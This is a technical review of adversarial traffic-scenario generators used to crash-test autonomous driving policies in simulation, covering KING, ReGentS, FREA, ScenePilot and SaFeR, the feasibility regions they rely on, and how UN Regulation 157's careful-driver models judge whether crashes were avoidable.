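Most of the experiments attack AIM-BEV, a policy trained by imitation learning. It receives a top-down grid showing the true road layout and positions of nearby vehicles, and it plans four future positions that controllers turn into steering and throttle. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds and is divided into 80 steps. AIM-BEV replans at every step, so the attack runs in a closed loop, whereas AdvSim scored a single five-second plan.

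KING starts from ordinary traffic, in which a privileged expert (a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's true state) drives up to four other vehicles along routes near the ego vehicle's. KING can then change the steering and throttle of each of these vehicles at every step, which gives 640 values for four vehicles over 80 steps. The bicycle model, with parameters fitted to CARLA's default car, turns these values into paths.

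KING minimises

$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}},$$

where

$$\phi_{\text{ego}} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t(0,i), \qquad \phi_{\text{adv}} = -\min\Big(\min_{i \neq j,\,t} d_t(i,j),\; 1.25\text{ m}\Big).$$

Here $d_t(i,j)$ is the gap between the outlines of vehicles $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, and vehicle 0 is the ego vehicle. The cost $\phi_{\text{ego}}$ pulls only the adversary that is closest on average toward the ego vehicle, which discourages several vehicles from converging on it at once. The cost $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ pushes adversaries apart when they come within 1.25 m of each other. The cost $\phi_{\text{road}}$ becomes large when a corner of an adversary gets within about half a metre of the edge of the drivable area. With four adversaries, $\lambda$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 20.

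An attack succeeds only if the ego vehicle crashes before any adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary. The two penalties therefore raise the success rate even though they restrict the adversaries. With four adversaries, KING succeeded on 78.8% of routes with all three costs and on 60.0% with the attraction cost alone.

None of KING's costs penalises driving on the wrong side of the road. In *Supplementary Material for KING* (2022), Hanselmann and colleagues show vehicles that move into oncoming lanes or change lanes for no apparent reason, including some that never interact with the ego vehicle. They accept this because they are looking for rare situations, and they warn that stricter costs might produce fewer crashes. KING therefore constrains realism much less than STRIVE does.

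### The direct and the indirect gradient

Suppose an adversary brakes in front of the ego vehicle. Braking changes the adversary's later positions, and these change the distance between the two vehicles. This is the direct path from action to cost. Braking also changes what the policy observes, so the policy may brake too, which moves the ego vehicle and changes the distance again. This indirect path runs through the renderer and the policy. The full derivative of the cost with respect to adversary $i$'s action at time $t$ contains both:

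$$\frac{dC}{da^i_t} = \sum_{k>t}\Bigg(\underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^i_k}\,\frac{ds^i_k}{da^i_t}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^0_k}\,\frac{ds^0_k}{da^i_t}}_{\text{indirect}}\Bigg),$$

where $s^i_k$ is the position, heading and speed of vehicle $i$ at time $k$. KING drops the indirect term, so each update treats the ego vehicle's path as fixed.

KING limits the resulting error by running the real policy again after every update. If the ego vehicle has braked in response, the next update starts from its new path. However, the gradient lacks information about how to exploit a reaction, such as which small movement would lead the ego vehicle to pull out, though KING can still come across such a movement.

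Gradients are useful here because some actions have far more effect than others. An extra 0.1 m/s² of acceleration during one step makes a car 0.025 m/s faster, which carries it about 0.25 m farther over the next ten seconds. The same change in the last step before contact moves it only about 3 mm farther. The effect of steering also grows with time. For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase travelling at 4 m/s, one extra degree of steering for one step turns the car by about 0.36 degrees, which puts it about 0.25 m to the side ten seconds later.

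A black-box search can find these differences only by trial and error, while one backward pass through the bicycle model computes the effect of each of the 640 numbers. Measuring them by changing one number at a time would take 641 simulations. At the 1.48 seconds that random search needs per simulation with four adversaries, one update would take about 16 minutes.

### KING against black-box search

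Hanselmann and colleagues compared the methods on 80 routes through junctions on four CARLA maps. They attacked each route with one, two and four adversaries, for 240 attacks per method, and limited each attack to 180 seconds on one GPU. The table gives the share of routes on which the search found a valid crash.

| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
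|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING (direct path only) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Direct and indirect paths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 3.26 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.73 |
| SimBA (random steps, kept if they help) | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 1.38 |
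| Bandit-TD (estimated gradients) | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 4.43 |

The paper advertises a 20% higher success rate than black-box optimisation, which is a relative gain. KING succeeded in 198 attacks and CMA-ES, the best black-box method, in 164, so their success rates differ by 14 percentage points.

The gain comes mainly from the harder scenarios. KING needed an average of 7.8 seconds of computing to find crashes in half of all scenarios, and CMA-ES needed 8.2. With one adversary, CMA-ES and random search were slightly faster than KING, but with four, KING needed 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES needed 9.4.

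Bayesian optimisation was by far the best method in AdvSim's comparison, but it did slightly worse than random search in KING's. Wang and colleagues had attributed its success in AdvSim to describing paths with only a few numbers, and KING's search space has between 160 and 640 dimensions.

A much cruder attack did nearly as well as the black-box methods. Hanselmann and colleagues found the adversary that came closest to a collision, went back one second from that moment, and shifted the vehicle by up to 2 m and turned it by up to 15 degrees. With four adversaries, this caused valid crashes on 61.3% of the routes, the same share as SimBA. AIM-BEV is evidently easy to crash, so the success rates in the table are more useful for comparing the search methods than for judging how strong any of them would be against a better driver.

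### How much the indirect path is worth

AIM-BEV and the program that draws its top-down grid are both differentiable, so Hanselmann and colleagues could test what KING loses by dropping the indirect path. The full gradient, which uses both paths, had a success rate of 75.8% in the April 2022 preprint and 79.2% in the published version. KING succeeded there in only eight more attacks out of 240, and with four adversaries the full gradient was ahead by one attack.

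Most of this lead probably comes from speed. In 180 seconds the search can make about 95 updates with the direct path alone and about 55 with both paths. In a preliminary experiment with equal numbers of updates, the two versions achieved similar results. The full gradient also sometimes grew without limit, so Hanselmann and colleagues had to cap the part that passes through the rendered grid. For this policy, then, information about the ego vehicle's reactions brought little or no benefit.

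This may not be true of stronger policies. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to matter more as policies become harder to attack. That seems likely, because a good driver would avoid most vehicles that simply approach it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* feeds true positions instead of images to a frozen copy of the planner's decision-making part. This restores the path through the policy for camera-based planners without the renderer's computation.

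### More adversaries

KING's success rate falls from 86.3% with one adversary to 78.8% with four, a difference of six routes out of 80. Most of the black-box methods do best with two adversaries. According to Hanselmann and colleagues, adding a second vehicle makes it easier to find one that can reach the ego vehicle, but with four it becomes harder to keep them all on the road and apart from each other. Going from two adversaries to four lowers CMA-ES's success rate by 12.5 points and KING's by less than 4 points.

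### TransFuser and its sensors

TransFuser drives using front-facing camera and lidar inputs, which CARLA's graphics engine renders. Gradients cannot pass through this engine, so the full gradient is unavailable. KING uses the engine only to run the scenario forward, so it can attack TransFuser without changes to the method.

Hanselmann and colleagues report crashes in at least 80% of scenarios with four adversaries for both TransFuser and AIM-BEV, although the figure in their table is 78.8% for AIM-BEV. Each policy had crashed on only 17.5% of intersection routes with dense traffic and hand-written dangerous situations. The routes and maps differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the attack alone. Still, the TransFuser result shows that the direct path can be enough to attack a policy that drives from sensors.

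The TransFuser version in this test dates from 2021 and AIM-BEV from 2022. Both plan from a single moment's observation, so neither can directly observe another vehicle's speed or whether it is slowing down. AIM-BEV's grid also leaves out the area behind the car, which Hanselmann and colleagues blame for some of its trouble with merging. A newer planner that uses several past frames and covers all directions should avoid at least some of these crashes.

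### Crashes the expert could avoid

Hanselmann and colleagues then let the privileged expert drive the ego vehicle while the adversaries repeated their final paths. For each policy, the expert failed to find a safe way through about 20% of the scenarios. The researchers sorted the crashes from the remaining, solvable scenarios into six groups and used solvable scenarios to fine-tune AIM-BEV.

The exact share of solvable crashes for AIM-BEV is unclear. The supplement reports that 76.25% of KING's scenarios with four adversaries were solvable, apparently as a share of the crashes found. But KING caused 63 crashes in this setting, and no whole number out of 63 gives 76.25%, while 61 out of 80 does. If 19 of the 80 routes had an unsolvable crash, then 30% of the 63 crashes were unsolvable.

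The expert predicts the motion of every vehicle within 30 m by holding its current steering and throttle constant, for one second on open road and four seconds in a junction. It brakes if any predicted outline overlaps with its own. The expert has no access to the adversaries' future actions, whereas STRIVE's search for an escape path could use the whole future of the scenario, so the expert's test is stricter in this respect.

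The expert knows the true position, speed and controls of every nearby vehicle, including those approaching from behind or hidden by a truck. A policy that relies on sensors may detect a hidden vehicle too late to stop. A scenario that the expert can solve may therefore be unsolvable for such a policy, especially one with TransFuser's limited view.

The test can also err in other ways. The expert avoids collisions only by braking, so it may fail where a driver could have steered around the danger. It may also pass without having to avoid anything, because the adversaries' paths are fixed and an expert that reaches the junction a second later than AIM-BEV did may find it empty. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that a different driving style may be enough to solve some of the scenarios.

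### KING on recorded traffic

KING's original tests used orderly simulated traffic with at most four other vehicles. In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on 200 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each with up to 32 road users. They trained a policy with AIM-BEV's design for these scenes. It crashed in 25.5% of them without the attack, so they measured KING's success only on the remaining 149, where it caused a crash in 49.0%.

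This drop is not evidence against cutting the indirect path. Yin and colleagues used Waymax, a simulator that supplies exact gradients, and computed the full gradient. Their analysis blames other parts of the method, particularly the cost that attracts the adversary:

- It averages the distance over the whole scenario. In one example, an adversary about to turn right is pulled back towards the ego vehicle, although only its path before the intersection needed to change.
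- It attracts only the closest adversary, so the search may stay with its initial choice. In one scene it keeps trying to use a stopped car while another car is turning across the intersection.
- It often leads vehicles behind the ego vehicle to hit it from the rear, which the ego vehicle can hardly avoid in dense traffic.

The gradient can also steer an adversary the wrong way. Suppose the ego vehicle is stationary and the adversary starts 10 m ahead of it. If the adversary drives another 10 m straight ahead, it ends up 20 m away, but if it drives the same distance at 45 degrees, it ends up 18.5 m away. Turning away therefore lowers the cost. When the adversary's heading is exactly in line with the ego vehicle, the steering gradient is zero, but a slight error in a recorded heading is enough to start the turn, and each update can strengthen it. The adversary then swerves from side to side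 when it could have braked.

ReGentS cancels steering updates for adversaries in this position, and excludes stationary vehicles and most of those behind the ego vehicle. It caused crashes in 60.4% of the same 149 scenes, 17 more than KING, with fewer vehicles to choose from. This suggests that choosing a suitable adversary matters more than having many candidates. Its crash rate is still well below KING's original 82.5%, and the test does not separate the effect of recorded traffic from the effects of the new simulator and search settings.

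Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, ran KING on Waymo scenes in MetaDrive. It caused crashes in 40.9% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded trajectory and in 19.1% when a policy trained by reinforcement learning was driving. Other attacks also caused crashes much less often against the policy. The crash rate for CAT, which picks dangerous paths from a learned traffic forecast, fell from 94.9% to 30.3%.

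One of the realism figures for KING in this study looks wrong. The distance between its adversaries' speeds and natural speeds is 255.5, compared with 6 to 9 for every other method, yet its accelerations are the closest to natural ones. These results are hard to reconcile because speeds follow from accelerations. If the study made an error in implementing KING or converting its units, the success rates may be affected too.

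Researchers still use KING as a baseline, for instance in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026). *KG-ASG* (2026) lists the same success rates for KING as Nie and colleagues, to two decimal places, so its figures probably do not come from an independent test.

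## FREA and ScenePilot: attacks that leave the car a way out

STRIVE and KING look for a crash first and check afterwards whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. Three later methods make avoidability part of the attack. In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to threaten the ego vehicle only while a learned estimate indicates that an escape still exists. ScenePilot and SaFeR, both from 2026, apply a similar condition, ScenePilot with a physical formula and SaFeR inside a model of natural traffic. Natural-looking motion alone would not guarantee an escape because, as *From Attacks to Curricula* notes, a manoeuvre can make sense for the driver who performs it and still leave the ego vehicle no reasonable response.

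### The largest feasible region

FREA relies on the largest feasible region, the set of states from which at least one sequence of ego actions avoids a collision. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle with no room to steer around it. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop. The car is therefore inside the region with 10 m left and outside it with 5 m left, regardless of the driving policy.

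The definition comes from reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can still get to or stay out of:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t).$$

Here $h$ is −1 when every other vehicle is more than 0.1 m away and 18 otherwise. The maximum gives the value of $h$ at the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum selects the ego policy $\pi$ that makes this value lowest. The region consists of all states with $V^*(s) \le 0$.

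Nobody can try every policy, and watching a single one shows only what that policy can avoid. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded 300,000 interactions in CARLA. Two rule-based drivers supplied 100,000 each in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied the rest while an adversary attacked it. Two networks then learned from this fixed dataset. One estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves it towards

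$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma = 0.98$. The other network estimates $V(s)$ from these values. Its training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low, so $V$ settles near the value of the best actions in the data.

The penalty of 18 strongly affects which states count as hopeless, because squared-error training makes $Q$ an average over whatever followed in the data. If the best recorded action led to contact in a share $p$ of similar situations, the value is roughly $19p - 1$, which is positive once $p$ exceeds about 5%. A state from which the ego vehicle escaped nine times out of ten would therefore count as hopeless. With a penalty of 12, which Chen and colleagues also tried, the threshold would be nearly 8%. They chose settings that kept the average value close to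 zero, following earlier work on this kind of training, and then compared plots of the resulting regions, but neither step tests whether the boundary is in the right place.

### An adversary that backs off

FREA's adversary earns reward for approaching a point on the ego vehicle's route where the two could meet, and a bonus for getting within 2 m of it. It loses reward for hitting bystanders and gets none for hitting the ego vehicle. In simplified form, training scores each of its actions by

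$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{attack}} & \text{if the ego vehicle is in the region before and after the step} \\ -A_{\text{danger}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $A_{\text{attack}}$ is how much more reward the action brought than expected, and $A_{\text{danger}}$ is how much worse it made the ego vehicle's chances of escape. The minus sign follows the paper's description. Its printed formula has a plus, which would train the adversary to make matters worse.

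This rule applies regardless of who caused the danger. An ego vehicle can leave the region because the adversary cut in too late or because the ego's own policy failed to brake in time, and the adversary learns to give way in both cases. FREA may therefore prevent some of the crashes that would be the clearest evidence against the policy.

### Many near misses and few crashes

Chen and colleagues tested FREA at junctions in two CARLA towns. The ego vehicle in the table is a privileged expert. The unconstrained adversary has the same reward as FREA but no feasible region, and the penalised adversary loses some reward whenever the ego vehicle leaves the feasible region. For drives that ended in a crash, the last two columns show the share of states outside the region and the distance between the vehicles when the ego vehicle first left it.

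| Adversary | Town | Collision rate | States outside region | Distance on leaving region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | Town05 | 76.7% | 66.0% | 7.5 m |
| Unconstrained | Town05 | 37.5% | 35.6% | 10.6 m |
| Penalised | Town05 | 11.3% | 34.9% | 9.1 m |
| FREA | Town05 | 5.0% | 31.1% | 6.3 m |
| Unconstrained | Town02 | 30.0% | 51.2% | 12.4 m |
| Penalised | Town02 | 24.3% | 45.4% | 9.2 m |
| FREA | Town02 | 5.7% | 27.2% | 4.9 m |

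FREA's crashes are rarer, and by these measures the ego vehicle kept a way out for longer. But the evidence is limited. The collision rates are consistent with 80 drives in Town05 and 70 in Town02, which would mean only four FREA crashes in each town. The last two columns also come from the same learned region used to train FREA, so they show that training worked but are weak evidence of whether real escapes existed.

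Chen and colleagues judge FREA by near misses rather than by the collision rate, which it does not try to raise. They measure near misses using time to collision and post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a point and the other arriving there. FREA produced more near misses than ordinary traffic and about as many as the penalised adversary, while the unconstrained adversary produced the most.

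PlanT, a learned planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of images, crashed in 1% of drives in ordinary traffic, in 9% to 17% against FREA, and in 45% to 70% against the unconstrained adversary. Although FREA's attack is mild, a developer can learn from the increase in crashes it causes.

Attacks that the ego vehicle can avoid can still involve strange driving. The adversary receives no map, and the paper shows it crossing a solid yellow line, blocking a junction, and reversing to try again after the ego vehicle evaded its first attempt.

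### ScenePilot: what physics permits and what the policy manages

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *ScenePilot* to generate crashes that a car could physically avoid but the policy under test does not. They object that FREA's region depends on a particular controller. This is wrong about the region's definition, which uses the best of all policies, but it is a fair criticism of the estimate. The data came from two rule-based drivers, so the estimate probably misses escapes that neither driver tried.

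ScenePilot replaces the single region with two scores. The physical score $\sigma$ is a formula based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye. Ruan and colleagues remove the reaction time from those rules and assume that both vehicles brake as hard as they can. For two cars in the same lane, the main condition is that the gap must be at least

$$\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},$$

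where $v$ is speed, $a$ is maximum braking, and $r$ and $f$ mark the rear and front car. A similar distance applies sideways. The formula then credits the ego vehicle with the sideways room it could gain before contact and combines the shortfalls into $\sigma$, which is meant to be negative only when neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash.

The risk score $\phi$ is a small network that estimates how close this particular policy is to crashing. It learns during simulation from 400,000 steps of hazardous traffic. Each step remaining before a certain crash multiplies the score by 0.95, so the score should be about 0.6 one second before impact and about 0.36 two seconds before.

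The adversary tries to raise $\phi$ while keeping $\sigma$ above a threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\sigma$ is below the threshold now or at the next step, training rewards the adversary only for restoring it, and otherwise only for adding risk. Ruan and colleagues call this step-level shielding. The constraint applies at each step because an average over the whole drive would let hundreds of harmless moments offset the few in which the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision.

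During training, the threshold $\varepsilon$ moves through eight levels from 0 to 0.35, changing every 100 episodes, then repeats the cycle. The collision rate was 37.6% for thresholds up to 0.1, 25.8% from 0.1 to 0.2, 10.7% from 0.2 to 0.3, and 7.0% from 0.3 to 0.35. At 0.35 it was zero. Developers can use the threshold to set how much room the adversary must leave, an option FREA does not offer.

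### ScenePilot's results by planner

Across SafeBench's eight scenario types, ScenePilot caused collisions in an average of 89.3% of runs against three drivers, each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. ChatScene, an earlier method that writes scenarios as program code, averaged 83.1%. ScenePilot's collision rate was 94.6% against the driver trained with SAC, 88.5% with PPO and 85.0% with TD3, where ChatScene's rate was slightly higher at 85.6%.

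These success rates don't represent a typical attack, because Ruan and colleagues trained an adversary for 3,000 episodes on each route, kept the ten most dangerous to the SAC driver, and replayed them against all three drivers. The drivers are also SafeBench's basic ones, which are poorly equipped.

In a smaller test of stronger planners, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 unprotected left-turn scenarios against Autopilot, CARLA's built-in driver, and replayed them with seven planners.

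| Ego vehicle | Collisions, KING | Collisions, ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent (rule-based) | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

ScenePilot's scenarios transfer better to AIM-BEV and TransFuser than KING's do, but their rate of 15% or 16% is far below the headline 89%. Most of that 89% reflects how poorly the SafeBench drivers avoid collisions.

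The table can also be used to check roughly whether the crashes were avoidable, which the paper does not do. In ScenePilot's 100 scenarios, BehaviorAgent crashed in 77 and Autopilot in only 11, so Autopilot survived at least 66 of the 77 (86%), though perhaps only because it reached the junction at a different time. KING does better on this measure, because AIM-BEV survived all 100 of its scenarios. This check therefore gives no evidence that ScenePilot's physical score made these left turns more avoidable than KING's.

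Ruan and colleagues instead measure the share of moments before each crash when $\sigma$ is negative, leaving out the last 0.8 seconds. This share was much lower for ScenePilot than for ChatScene. But only ScenePilot was trained on $\sigma$, so it would probably do better on this measure even if the formula were a poor guide to whether the car could really escape.

### SaFeR: the most dangerous of the likely moves

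Unlike FREA and ScenePilot, which train an adversary with no built-in model of how people drive, *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a traffic model trained on Waymo recordings. This model represents driving as a sequence of motion tokens, each combining one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, and predicts how likely each of the 3,969 tokens is to come next.

Twice a second, SaFeR takes the adversary's 20 most likely tokens, discards any that would push the ego vehicle out of a learned feasible region, and picks the remaining one that brings the two vehicles closest. If all 20 would push the ego vehicle out, SaFeR picks the one that pushes it out least. SaFeR learns the region as in FREA, from 300,000 interactions from other planners and simulators.

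Cui and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 nuPlan scenes. They measured collisions with an ego vehicle that replays its recorded path, then let Diffusion Planner drive and counted the scenarios it solved.

| Method | Collisions, Waymo | Solved, Waymo | Collisions, nuPlan | Solved, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT (generates crashes in reverse) | 91.5% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 31.0% |
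| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Safe-Sim (guided diffusion) | 61.6% | 54.9% | 74.9% | 61.5% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% | – | – |

The last row is the best evidence in any of the three papers that a feasibility constraint is worth having. Adding the region lowered the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and raised the share of solved scenarios by 33.8 points.

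However, a weak attack also gets a high solution rate, so the two columns have to be read together. When SaFeR could choose among only ten tokens, it hit the replayed car in 20.3% of scenes, and Diffusion Planner solved 90.1%. SaFeR beats FREA in both columns on both datasets.

ScenePilot is harder to rank because no study compares it directly with either of the other methods. It caused the most crashes, but it was tested against much weaker drivers, and its paper reports no solution rate. For a developer who wants strong attacks that still leave the car a way out, SaFeR currently has the better evidence.

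### When the estimate is wrong

If the estimated region is too large, some unavoidable crashes are counted as avoidable, and the developer wrongly blames the policy for them. ScenePilot's formula can make this error because it assumes the ego vehicle has room to swerve, without checking whether a third car or a wall is in the way. It also assumes the policy reacts instantly, but a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m if its policy takes half a second to respond.

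These errors are unlikely to stay rare. Training pushes the adversary toward the most dangerous states that the estimate still permits, and states wrongly marked as safe are among the most dangerous. An estimate that is right for 99% of recorded traffic could therefore be wrong for far more than 1% of the attacks.

If the region is too small, the adversary avoids situations that a good driver could handle, and the policy looks safer than it is. Situations that require hard braking or a quick swerve disappear first, and those are the ones a developer most needs to test. FREA's 5% collision rate could therefore mean that the ego vehicle drives well or that the adversary avoids too many difficult situations.

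ScenePilot's formula errs in this direction too. It assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s² and the adversary at no more than 4 m/s², so what ScenePilot calls the physical limit is closer to the limit of firm everyday braking. Under these assumptions, an ego vehicle at 10 m/s behind an adversary at 6 m/s needs a gap of 12.2 m, but it would need only 2 m if it could brake at 8 m/s². *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) assumes 6.5 m/s² in its simple test of avoidability, which it describes as no substitute for reachability analysis.

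None of the three papers compares its region with an independent solver. Chen and colleagues plot an infeasible area that grows with speed, as it should, but acknowledge that the region is unstable under different training settings, which they attribute to too little data. SaFeR comes closest to an independent check, because a scenario that Diffusion Planner survives must have had a way out. But Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the data used for SaFeR's region, so the region may partly describe what this planner can avoid. Running the scenarios with a different planner would be a better test.

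*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several methods that compute the ego vehicle's remaining drivable area directly and independently of any planner. The paper's own generator produces an explicit escape path for each scenario and keeps the ego vehicle on its original course until the attack has begun and a reaction delay has passed. Running a check of this kind on a few hundred of FREA's or SaFeR's scenarios would show how often the learned boundary is wrong, and in which direction.

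## When a generated crash counts as a failure of the driving policy

FREA, ScenePilot and SaFeR count a crash as a failure of the driving policy only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it. Researchers and regulators also ask whether real drivers behave like the adversary, whether a careful human would have avoided the crash, who was to blame, and whether the crash happens again in another simulator. These tests can give different results for the same crash, even in a simple cut-in.

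### One cut-in at different reaction times

The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a car doing 12 m/s moves into its lane and holds that speed. The ego vehicle has to lose the difference of 8 m/s before the gap closes, so it needs a gap of at least

$$d = \Delta v\, t_r + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. With one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 8 + 5.3 = 13.3 m. It can avoid a crash if the gap is 20 m but not if it is 10 m.

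| Reaction time | Gap needed | Outcome with a 10 m gap | Outcome with a 20 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9.3 m | No crash | No crash |
| 1.0 s | 13.3 m | Impact at 6.3 m/s | No crash |
| 1.5 s | 17.3 m | Impact at 8 m/s, before braking | No crash |
| 2.0 s | 21.3 m | Impact at 8 m/s, before braking | Impact at 4 m/s |

Every additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.8 m to the required gap. A driver who reacts within 0.58 seconds avoids the crash even with a 10 m gap, and one who needs more than 1.83 seconds crashes even with a 20 m gap. The braking rate matters less here, since braking at 8 m/s² would lower the required gap to 12 m and braking at 4 m/s² would raise it to 16 m.

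What the intruder does after cutting in matters far more. If it immediately brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill, the ego vehicle needs an initial gap of 41.3 m to avoid a crash. An adversary that cuts in 20 m ahead can therefore make an avoidable crash unavoidable just by braking.

### Physical limits and likelihood

Requiring the adversary's motion to be physically possible is the easiest test to justify. No car will meet a van that slides sideways at full speed, so a developer gains nothing by preparing for one. But the test excludes very little. If an adversary enters the lane 2 m ahead of the ego vehicle, its motion is physically possible, but braking could not prevent the crash even with no reaction time. Limits on motion can also be too strict. AdvSim's 2 m/s² cap on braking would exclude an ordinary emergency stop.

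The likelihood of a scenario helps developers decide which mistakes to fix first, because a mistake that everyday traffic triggers is more urgent than one that needs a bizarre manoeuvre. Estimating a crash rate also requires this likelihood, which Feng and colleagues account for with importance weights.

A manoeuvre's low likelihood is a poor reason to dismiss the crash it causes. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter a manoeuvre that occurs once in ten million miles about ten times a year. Likelihood scores are also least reliable for behaviour that leads to collisions, since the recordings that Rempe and colleagues used contain none. Even a likely manoeuvre can make a crash unavoidable, so a crash in natural traffic may not be evidence of a flaw in the policy.

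### Avoidable by which driver

The main argument for counting only avoidable crashes, given by Chen and colleagues, is that testing is meant to improve the driving system, and a crash that no policy could have prevented gives a developer nothing to improve. This rule is hard to apply because it requires deciding what the imagined driver can do. With perfect foresight, the ego vehicle could slow down before the intruder moved, and even a 2 m cut-in would be avoidable.

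Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on steering. Ruan and colleagues point out that a car may still be able to swerve when it can no longer stop. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² takes 5.3 m after the reaction time, while moving 2 m to the side by accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, or 7.2 m of closing distance. At 16 m/s, braking takes 21.3 m and the swerve only 14.3 m. A test that considers only braking would therefore classify some crashes as unavoidable when a swerve could have prevented them, provided the next lane was free.

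A developer could set the reaction time to the delay of the car's own sensors and computers. This would show what the car could have done, but a slower system would have more of its crashes counted as unavoidable. If detection took two seconds, for example, the 20 m cut-in would count as unavoidable. Regulators have chosen to compare the car with a careful human instead, which avoids this problem.

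### The careful human in UN rules

UNECE, the UN body that develops international vehicle regulations, has set numerical limits for cut-ins in Regulation No. 157. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where TTC is the time to collision when the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The intruder's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

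In the cut-in example, the limit is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of 8.1 m, so a system under this regulation would have to avoid the 10 m cut-in, which is unavoidable with a one-second reaction. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap at different times. The gap shrinks by 5.8 m during the 0.72 seconds of visible movement, so the rule's 8.1 m limit corresponds to about 13.9 m when the movement first becomes visible, close to the 13.3 m in the example. If a study reports a cut-in gap without saying when it was measured, readers can't tell whether the crash counts as a failure of the policy.

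An adversary can also use the visibility condition to get around the rule. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has to move roughly 1.2 m sideways to reach the reference point. If it moves sideways faster than about 1.7 m/s, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds and the numerical rule no longer applies. The rule also doesn't cover an intruder that brakes after cutting in, like the adversaries in Pal and colleagues' work.

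An annex to the regulation describes two simulated drivers that can help decide which crashes a competent and careful human could prevent. One uses fixed thresholds. It detects a car cutting in once that car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after 0.6 seconds. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. In the cut-in example, it needs a gap of about 15.7 m at the moment of detection to avoid a crash.

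The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

### How the simulated drivers compare with people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. In each case, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the human driver had braked to avoid a crash. They reconstructed the slower car's path from video, removed the human's braking and let each model drive instead. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

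| Driver | Crashes | Timing compared with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 3 | Later in 27 of 34 events, median 0.5 s later |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | Earlier in 28 of 38 events, median 0.7 s earlier |

The threshold model did not brake in the other four events, and none of them ended in a crash. Its three crashes happened when the intruder moved sideways quickly, because its braking delay is the same for a sharp swerve as for a slow drift. By contrast, 63% of the human drivers began braking while the intruder was still entirely in its own lane.

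The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. If a model slows down for every small drift, it may avoid a crash in a later cut-in that a careful human could not have avoided. That crash would then count as preventable, and the automated car would be held to a stricter standard than intended.

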